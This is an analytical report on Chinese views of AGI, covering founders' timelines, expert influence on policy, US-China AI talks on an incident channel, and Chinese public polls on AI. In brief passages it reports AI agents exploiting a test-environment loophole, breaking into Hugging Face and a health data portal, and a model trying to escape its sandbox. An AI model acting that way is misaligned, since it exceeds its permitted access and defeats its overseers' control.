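Scholars at state-linked institutes mostly discuss AGI in terms of relations between countries. Li Yan of CICIR, the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, treated Claude Mythos mainly as a reason for China to become technologically independent. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that AGI could reshape economies, government and the balance of power, but that nobody can predict when it will arrive. He says the United States bets on ever more capable models, while China builds computing networks, data systems and applications from which general abilities could grow. His contribution appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial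 Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

Lu also claims that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". His essay appeared in the collection in June 2026, three months after the Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. He may have written it before March, since the latest policy he cites is from January. Or he may read the phrase as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, in which case even a Chinese specialist on the subject doesn't think the government has named AGI as a goal.

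### What founders say they are building

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. In July that year he told a Chinese interviewer that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would arrive within our lifetimes. Chan shows that other founders are equally open about the goal. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai), says the company exists to find out what AGI is, and Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his mission to reach it.

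In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the industry now regarded AI with human-level general abilities as a certainty, and that AI would then develop into a superintelligence that could improve itself.

No official text comes close to the founders' statements about AGI. The Five-Year Plan only asks researchers to explore paths to AGI, and officials set dates for how many people will use AI, never for when AI will match human abilities. Chan says Chinese founders are less hurried than American ones, which puts them slightly closer to the government, but their timelines would still disrupt its plans. In 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years. The early end of that range is 2035, the year by which the State Council expects to have an "intelligent economy" in which people still have jobs.

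During 2026 the founders began to talk more about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of building AI. In January Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that computers store more, search faster and can write more complex programs than people, and that combining these strengths might produce a "superintelligence" that exceeds people "in certain areas". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would bring new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

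In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a preprint, "The Last AI Built by Humans", which defines five levels of AI self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). At the lowest level, people still lead the work, and at the highest, AI improves its own methods of improvement. The researchers acknowledged that the computing power this requires might cost more than the improvements are worth. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the British computer scientist Peter Bentley called the idea of AIs producing ever better AIs by themselves "nonsense", partly because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world.

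Some companies now seem to be moving towards this American theory of AGI and away from the slower route through the physical world that Qian found most Chinese scientists favoured. Officials could eventually hear shorter timelines as a result, although the leadership has not publicly adopted either theory.

Founders say much less about danger. At AGI-Next, Yang quoted an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi, that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Liang co-wrote a DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and, in an account for the Asia Society, concluded from his conversations there that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as following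 government rules and rarely prioritised loss of control.

China's position behind the United States partly explains this. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint (*China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026) that an existential threat seemed distant because they trailed their American rivals by months or more. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". Chinese developers may encounter such risks soon. An American security company found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the isolated environment used for a cybersecurity test.

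Another explanation is what founders mean by AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to equal people but not to far surpass them. Someone who imagines AGI as a very good employee has less reason to fear losing control of it than someone who imagines a superior mind. Wu's speech shows that this isn't true of every company.

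The term "AGI" means very little to some people in the AI business. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined a Chinese website called "Way to AGI" that had attracted more than 2 million visitors. She found hundreds of documents there, many of them about making money from AI products, but only two articles on AGI itself.

### How expert views reach leaders

Experts can reach China's leaders in several ways, but outsiders usually see only that a contact took place:

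| Route | What the public record shows | What analysts have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo lectures | Gao and Zheng spoke about AI | Whether they discussed AGI, and whether anyone agreed |
| Political advisory bodies | In March 2023 Zhu, a member of the national advisory conference, proposed giving AGI the priority that China once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites | Whether this led to the Politburo's sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng* a month later |
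| Internal reports | Research institutes send confidential papers to officials, and leaders sometimes write instructions on them | What the papers say about AGI |
| Drafting of plans | Scientists and planners use similar terms | Who took the terms from whom |
| Meetings with founders | Liang attended meetings with Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025; MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, met Li in January 2026 | Whether AGI came up |

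The most detailed evidence of scientists' influence comes from the drafting of plans. Qian argues that AGI-minded scientists are gaining influence, citing the use of their ideas in the 15th Five-Year Plan. In a 2025 speech on AGI, Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua talked about swarms of agents producing collective intelligence, and the plan lists "swarm intelligence". Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said in 2024 that AGI would come from a fusion of generalist and specialist models, and the plan calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel.

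The State Council had already used the same Chinese term for swarm intelligence, *qunti zhineng* (群体智能), in its 2017 AI plan. Zhang may have taken the phrase from government policy, or both may have drawn on vocabulary that Chinese AI researchers have shared for a decade. Zhou wants to combine general and specialist abilities in one system, whereas the planners want two kinds of product.

The 2017 plan is a better example of expert influence. In 2016, Pan Yunhe set out a programme for "AI 2.0", and the State Council adopted its main research categories in the plan. Pan was a former executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose duties include advising the government. His case shows that scientists can decide which fields a plan supports, but not that they can persuade leaders to expect a machine as intelligent as a person.

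Liang's two meetings with Chinese leaders have received more attention than they deserve. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, he attended a discussion where Li Qiang gathered opinions on the draft government work report. In February he was in the audience when Xi met private entrepreneurs, but he was not among the six business leaders state media named as speakers. Xi may have wanted to show the country that he valued DeepSeek, but there is no public evidence that he asked its founder when AGI would arrive.

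Experts have had more visible influence over institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Xue, Yao and Zeng helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association. At the Shanghai conference, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The remarks do resemble the researcher's views, but Xi's drafters could have found the same ideas in existing Chinese policy documents.

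### Track II dialogues

Scholars, scientists and retired officers from China and the United States also meet in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks where participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held 14 rounds on AI and international security between October 2019 and mid-2026. They also produced reports on AI terminology, which are useful when one side says "safety" for what the other calls "security".

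Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes in the Tsinghua collection that such dialogues have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and that many experts on both sides share the same concerns. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently, according to a Reuters analysis reported by HuffPost Greece.

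Others who attend such meetings emphasise the differences. Geopolitechs, whose author has joined many of them, reports that Americans argue constantly about when AGI will arrive and what will follow, whereas Chinese academics and companies often disagree about what the term means. Graylin, the Asia Society contributor, came back from Shanghai convinced that proposals based on loss-of-control scenarios were unlikely to win support in China. He thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects.

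These accounts can all be accurate, because the participants met different people. Xiao describes talks among experts who had chosen to discuss AI risks, while Graylin also spoke to people in companies and contacts close to the regulators. The Chinese side of a Track II dialogue is unlikely to be a fair sample of the country's experts, let alone its officials. Chinese participants usually need good English and their institution's permission to meet Americans, and they tend to believe that cooperation is possible. Xiao, Sun Chenghao and Lu all work on security or international relations. The NDRC officials who run AI Plus have less reason to attend, and serving generals are less free to do so.

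Chinese participants also know what worries their American counterparts. A scholar who wants the talks to continue may emphasise shared fears of runaway AI, and one who wants the chip restrictions lifted may argue that the restrictions make cooperation harder. Xiao similarly uses her essay to ask Washington to stop viewing AI only through rivalry and technological containment. Her government takes the same position, but that doesn't make her account of shared concerns false.

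### Surveys of researchers

No good survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on AGI seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Such a survey could show whether the Chinese experts who speak to foreigners are typical. Older evidence is only a rough guide. In a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, those with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years. Those with first degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The Asian group was not limited to China and could include people working in the United States. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers have always expected slower progress.

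Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and only 7.5% disagreed. The sample included future scientists and officials, but it covered only two elite universities and predates reasoning models and capable agents.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Founders want investors, customers and the state's approval, and talking about AGI can help them attract the first two. Zhang Peng described Zhipu's search for AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Wu gave his speech at the annual conference of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and would benefit from the future he described, in which vast amounts of it are needed. Liang's 2024 statement is better evidence of what he believed, because his hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek and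 he was not looking for outside investors. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so he has to consider the government's views more than he did then.

Statements that could hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Just after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong, Tang told the AGI-Next audience that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening". An executive who only wanted to please new shareholders would be unlikely to say this, although it also strengthens the case for more money and chips.

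Scientists compete for public funds, and their statements can help them do so. Researchers who work on robots often say AGI requires a body, and Zhu's criticism of company founders helps BIGAI present itself as the serious alternative. They may still believe what they say, since people also choose work that fits their beliefs. Zeng's warnings bring attention to his safety institute, but he has less to gain from those that go beyond the official position. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, whereas Beijing has dismissed some foreign calls to slow AI as "fearmongering".

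Zeng's independence makes it more likely that he says what he thinks, and less likely that his words reflect Xi's views. The opposite may be true of a scholar at CICIR, who has less freedom to depart from official views and may be testing a new position for the government. One article is not enough to show such a test, but the evidence would be much stronger if scholars at several institutes began making the same new argument within a few weeks and officials then repeated it.

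Silence about AGI is harder to interpret than a statement, because companies can work towards it without saying so. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. According to Qian, neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. The institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus. Officials reading its report might see the system as a useful tool for industry, whereas an American laboratory would see it as AI beginning to build its successor.

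## Talks with the United States and China's international proposals

China's diplomacy is a partial test of what its leaders say about AI, since another government may ask in negotiations what they mean by human control and want something in return. The test is still weak because China has mostly agreed only to hold talks or to find a faster way to communicate in an emergency.

### From Bletchley to Washington

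On 1 November 2023 China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly through "unintended issues of control". Chinese plans of the time contained no warning as blunt as this. But the British hosts led the drafting, and the declaration was not binding. In May 2024 Chinese officials attended the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement on severe risks.

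On 14 May 2024, the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, and the American team came from the White House and the State Department. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides published no joint statement and held no second round under Joe Biden, although he and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November.

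Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two summits together produced trade and investment mechanisms, a tariff framework and an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The formal talks on AI date from September, when the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York shortly before the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI and placed it under the existing trade mechanism. The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this was the first only under that mechanism.

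### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American text, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's. The two are very similar apart from the name of the technology:

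| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Topics | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Emergency contact | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined in the passages quoted |
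| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says "AI" |

Reuters reported in September that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", a reply that acknowledged Trump's preferred term without adopting it. Phoenix Television (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, put the Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), in quotation marks when it covered a speech by Bessent in November.

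Beijing declined to adopt "superintelligence" as a new label for the whole field, which did not mean it had rejected the idea of superintelligence. Chinese laws and plans all use *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"), and officials who saw a different term in a summit document would have had to work out whether policy had changed. In Chinese, *chaoji zhineng* ("superintelligence") still refers to machines far more intelligent than people, so readers might have thought that the two presidents were negotiating about such machines. China also uses its normal term with other countries. In November it agreed with Australia to set up an "AI dialogue" on safety, governance and applications, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

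The choice of name is a small piece of evidence about how China's leaders see AI. They could easily have used it to signal alarm about superintelligence, but they did not. They may not have been alarmed, or they may have cared more about using their own terms.

### The round due in November

Bessent said on 21 September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily (2026). He expected them to discuss a hotline and risks such as AI agents that nobody can control. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, Wallstreetcn reported.

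In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September texts mention neither testing nor release.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. The article places this after his remarks on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, so he seems to have treated AI as one of several practical matters for cooperation.

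The reported understanding on human control of military AI rests on what Bessent told CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's sentence in the Chinese account covers all AI and does not mention the military, so the two accounts differ greatly on what China promised. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a narrower promise, or described part of the conversation that Beijing chose to leave out.

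The presidents' meeting was probably not the planned round of the dialogue. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for that round and were preparing it under the trade mechanism, but other outlets do not seem to have given that date. In a photo caption on 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, but it may have been repeating the September terms.

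By early December neither government was known to have publicly confirmed that the round had taken place, so who attended and what they agreed are unknown. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Miami, which would have given the officials a reason to postpone.

### How an incident channel would work

The case for a channel became much easier to make in July 2026, when AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would reassure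 the other.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The company would have to notice and tell the U.S. government. American officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and, if so, send a message to someone in Beijing who was on duty and had the authority to act. That person would need to reach the hospital, probably through the internet regulator, and tell its engineers how to shut the agent out.

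Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably dedicated technical staff. He thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for notification. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a Chinese database but copied nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

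By early December, only some of these parts existed in public:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | Both governments accepted the idea in September | Published rules for using the channel |
| Reporting in China | Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents, sometimes within an hour | A clear duty to report a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory |
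| Reporting in the United States | California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents | A general federal duty for AI developers |
| Threshold | Proposals from outside experts | An agreed definition of an incident |
| Contact points | He and Bessent lead the dialogue | Named offices that can answer at any hour |

China's reporting rules, in force since November 2025, would probably work well for the hospital. They would work less well if a Chinese model tried to escape from its test environment and engineers stopped it, because the attempt might not have damaged any network. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI are only advisory.

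California's law has a different weakness, which is that even its shortest reporting deadline is slow for a hotline. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Their reports go to a state emergency office, which would have to pass them to Washington before anyone could warn Beijing.

The hardest problem is trust, because a government that had launched a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. To be believed, a government claiming an accident would have to supply details that the other side could check, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. But those details might reveal how an advanced model works or which defences had failed. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such information.

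An urgent warning also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have improved since then. The two countries' working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That group could pass on a warning, but defence officials may not know much about a civilian company's AI model.

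The most specific Chinese ideas came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In a post republished by Wallstreetcn, it cited someone involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The account suggested three subjects. The first was a common way of grading AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control (*shikong*). The second was rules on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen to a government that failed to comply. The third was a larger role for other countries.

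The first two show that someone on the Chinese side had thought about the details. A penalty for staying silent would constrain Beijing as well as Washington. But the account did not present the list as the government's position, and state media can suggest ideas that negotiators later drop.

### China's own proposals

China had set out its general position before any of these talks. On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, which finances infrastructure abroad. The initiative called for AI to always remain under human control, a phrase Xi used again in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2026. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions the day before the announcement, and the initiative also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

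Beijing has hardly changed this language since. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November 2026, Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service.

In July 2025 Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points concern the spread of AI, including digital infrastructure, data, open-source technology, uses in industry and government, and help for developing countries. The plan gives the United Nations a central role. One point, on safety, calls for risk assessments, systems for testing AI, and sharing information about threats and emergency responses. So China had endorsed the basic idea of an incident channel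 a year before the Hugging Face attack, though the plan didn't specify who should report what to whom.

Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Chinese officials gave it three purposes: to promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and coordinate countries' rules and technical standards. They did not propose giving it the power to inspect laboratories or stop the release of an AI system. By the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China was signing up members.

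An organisation of this kind could help a country such as Cambodia train engineers or adapt an open-weight model to its own language. It could do much less about dangerous frontier models without American participation, which looks unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Of the items on Yuyuan Tantian's list, Washington is therefore least likely to accept China's wish to bring more countries into the discussion.

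### Three explanations

If Chinese leaders mainly fear accidents, they should want precise rules for reporting them, send people who understand the technology, and keep talking when relations deteriorate. The Yuyuan Tantian post fits the first prediction, though it is an unofficial source. The leadership also kept AI safety on the agenda in Shenzhen three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, which fits the third.

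But China has not publicly named a technical contact, and it put the subject under a vice-premier who handles trade. Much of the initiative for the channel also came from Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent had focused on creating it before the summit. Accepting an American proposal that requires China to give up almost nothing is weaker evidence of fear than making the proposal would have been.

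A government that mainly wanted looser chip controls would make progress on AI safety depend on progress on chips. The Geneva talks fit this pattern, since the Chinese delegation used them to complain about restrictions. Placing AI under the trade mechanism would also make such a bargain easier, because the same officials could discuss both. But that arrangement may just have been convenient, since Bessent leads the American side on trade and was also keen to discuss AI.

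The chip rule of 16 November was the best test so far of the prediction that China would openly link the AI talks to chip controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and the foreign ministry said the rule went against the two sides' consensus, according to World Journal. Yet Xi met Trump as planned, and China is not known to have threatened to suspend the AI dialogue. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. The prediction therefore failed in Shenzhen. Beijing may still value the AI talks because they keep relations warm enough to discourage further restrictions. Its refusal to let in most of the H200 chips doesn't rule this out, because a government can protect its own chipmakers and still want foreign controls to end.

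If China is seeking standing among developing countries, as the third explanation holds, we would expect its proposals to favour large organisations, give the United Nations an important role and emphasise access to AI more than limits. China's proposals do all three. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly also adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. But a private channel between Beijing and Washington does nothing for developing countries such as Cambodia, and it rather resembles the exclusive arrangements that Chinese diplomats criticise. A wish for recognition as America's equal would better explain the channel, and Xi could have that wish whether or not he worried about AI.

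A desire for standing among developing countries best explains the organisation and the action plan, while at least some fear of accidents best explains Beijing's interest in a channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in remarks reported by VOA that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. If he is right, the modest results are weak evidence that China's leaders lack concern.

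The November round could help distinguish between the motives. If Beijing quietly postponed it because of the new chip rule, that would greatly strengthen the second explanation. If the officials met anyway and agreed on thresholds and contact points, that would favour the first, especially if China also required its own companies to report near misses.

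## Surveys of the Chinese public

Chinese citizens have no vote on AI policy, but their government needs their goodwill because it wants them to adopt AI devices and agents within a few years. In most international surveys that include China, Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI and Americans are among the least. The gap looks smaller when one considers who answers these polls and what they are willing to say, but it probably doesn't disappear.

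### What the polls found

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the American public relations firm Edelman, found one of the largest gaps. In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025, and counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust. Chinese respondents were less sure about AI's growing use. Just over half embraced it, a tenth rejected it, and more than a third did neither.

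The polling company Ipsos asks people whether AI products and services have "more benefits than drawbacks". In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. By spring 2025, the Chinese share had risen nine points, to about 87%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the 2025 survey, 78% of Chinese respondents also expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed.

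A larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The Chinese results, in Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), are similar to Edelman's. In China, 92% accepted or approved of AI, and only 10% believed its risks outweigh its benefits. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, so many people must have accepted or approved of AI despite their worries.

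There is almost no gap between the two countries in fear of losing jobs to AI. In 2025, the American financial data company S&P Global asked 1,000 adult internet users in China and 2,500 in the United States whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job." Its *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 47% agreed in China and 45% in the United States, a difference within the margin of error.

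The table compares the main results. For the Melbourne study, the last column gives averages for groups of countries, taken from the study's global version, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025).

| Question | Poll and dates | China | United States or other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | Edelman, October 2025 | 87% | 32% |
| I embrace the growing use of AI | Edelman, October 2025 | 54% | 17% |
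| I reject the growing use of AI | Edelman, October 2025 | 10% | 49% |
| Business leaders aren't fully honest with employees about job cuts | Edelman, October 2025 | 39% | 70% |
| AI could someday eliminate my job | S&P Global, June 2025 (China), March 2025 (US) | 47% | 45% |
| Willing to trust AI | University of Melbourne and KPMG, from November 2024 | 68% | 39% (advanced economies) |
| Accept or approve of AI | Same study | 92% | 65% (advanced economies) |
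| AI regulation is necessary | Same study | 63% | 70% (all countries) |
| Current safeguards or laws are adequate | Same study | 69% | 43% (all countries) |

The two countries' totals on job loss are similar, but their patterns by age are opposite. Among people aged 18 to 24, only 9% of the Chinese strongly agreed that AI might eliminate their job, compared with 22% of the Americans. Among those aged 55 and over, 55% of the Chinese agreed at least somewhat, compared with 35% of the Americans. The figure for older Chinese is odd, because most Chinese women and many men have retired by 60. Some of these respondents may have been expressing general unease about AI, or worry about their children's jobs.

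The answers on regulation are also hard to take at face value. Only 49% of the Chinese respondents knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country, yet 69% considered the current safeguards sufficient. At least 20% therefore approved of the safeguards without knowing of any rules. They may have assumed the government was handling the issue, or chosen the answer that sounded most agreeable.

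Edelman's Chinese figures also vary a lot between surveys. Trust in AI was 78% in November 2023, 72% in late 2024 in the survey behind Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), and 87% in October 2025. Edelman (2025) worded the question the same way in the earlier survey, and the American figure hardly changed over the two years. Sampling error of about three points cannot explain the 15-point rise. DeepSeek released its R1 model between the last two surveys, and national pride may have raised trust in AI. The firm may also have reached a different mix of people.

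Chinese respondents report high trust in almost everything Edelman asks about. The firm's general index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China scores 80, tied with the United Arab Emirates for the highest score, while the United States scores 47 (Edelman, 2026). The gap is 33 points, compared with 55 for AI, so more than half of the difference over AI could come from Chinese respondents being more willing to trust institutions in general, or to say they do. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different surveys.

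The main questions in these polls don't cover whether AI will match or surpass people, or whether anyone could control it if it did. Researchers can learn from them whether people want a chatbot or fear for their jobs, but very little about what the public expects of AGI.

### Who is missing

All of these polls reached people online. About a fifth of China's population does not use the internet, including many older people in villages, and people who join survey panels are a small and unusual part of those who do. Ipsos has warned in its published methods that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about the Melbourne study, but adds that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education. Such an adjustment helps if the panel contains too few older or less educated people,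 but it does not correct for differences between, for example, farmers who join a panel and farmers who never go online.

The Melbourne study's results suggest that its sample was unusual. More than 90% of the Chinese employees in it said they intentionally used AI at work. In December 2024, while the survey was under way, China's official internet information centre counted 249 million users of generative AI, less than 18% of the population. The figures are not directly comparable, because the official one includes children and pensioners and leaves out older kinds of AI. Even so, it is very hard to believe that nine in ten Chinese workers, including builders, couriers and farm labourers, were using AI in their jobs that winter.

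Edelman describes its samples as representative by age, gender, region and, where applicable, ethnicity or nationality. It does not list education, income or whether respondents live in a city. When asked to choose whether people like them would gain real advantages from generative AI or be left behind, 36% of the poorest quarter of respondents in China expected to be left behind, compared with 21% of the richest quarter. If poor people are underrepresented, the national results will look too favourable.

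American online polls probably have the same bias, but it is likely smaller because fewer Americans are offline. The bias in the Chinese polls would have to be very large to explain the whole gap in trust. If, for illustration, Edelman's panel represented 70% of Chinese adults and only 40% of the others trusted AI, total trust would be about 73%, still more than twice the American figure.

The government also affects what foreign pollsters can ask. Under 2004 rules from the National Bureau of Statistics, a foreign organisation has to hire a licensed Chinese firm to conduct a survey in China. The firm also needs official approval for each project that studies social attitudes rather than markets. Pollsters who want to work in China again have good reason to leave out questions that might cause trouble.

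Answers to some of the most useful questions are missing for China. Edelman asked people in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but it did not ask this in China. It also left out political leanings there. Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Stanford HAI charts the answers for 30 countries, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. China is not in that chart, although it is in others from the same survey. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data and may not have included it in its own published reports.

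Neither organisation explains the gaps. The questions may have been too sensitive, or a local partner may have advised against them. Pollsters can still ask about the government indirectly. Edelman asked Chinese respondents how comfortable they were with their employer, business, the media and the government using AI. Between 66% and 77% were comfortable with each of the four, compared with 17% to 46% of Americans.

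Standard international questionnaires can also produce answers that mean little in China. In the Melbourne study, 58% of the Chinese respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. China has no competitive national elections, so they may have been thinking of village elections, foreign elections or no particular election.

### Preference falsification and list experiments

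People who join a poll may still not tell the truth. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social or political pressure leads people to state views they don't hold. A Chinese office worker who dislikes the government might tell an interviewer that she supports it, for fear that her answer will reach her employer or the police. Promises of anonymity may not reassure her, especially online, where she can assume somebody knows which device she is using.

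A list experiment lets survey respondents answer a sensitive question without revealing their views. Researchers divide people at random into two groups. They show the control group several harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the central government". If someone in the treatment group answers "three", nobody can tell whether the sensitive statement was among them.

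Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so they should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between their averages must come from the sensitive statement. For example, if the control group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the treatment group agrees with 2.75, the difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

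This estimate is fairly imprecise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 9 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 56% and 74%. If 90% of people say they support the government when researchers ask directly, the 25-point gap would be strong evidence of falsification, even with the margin of error.

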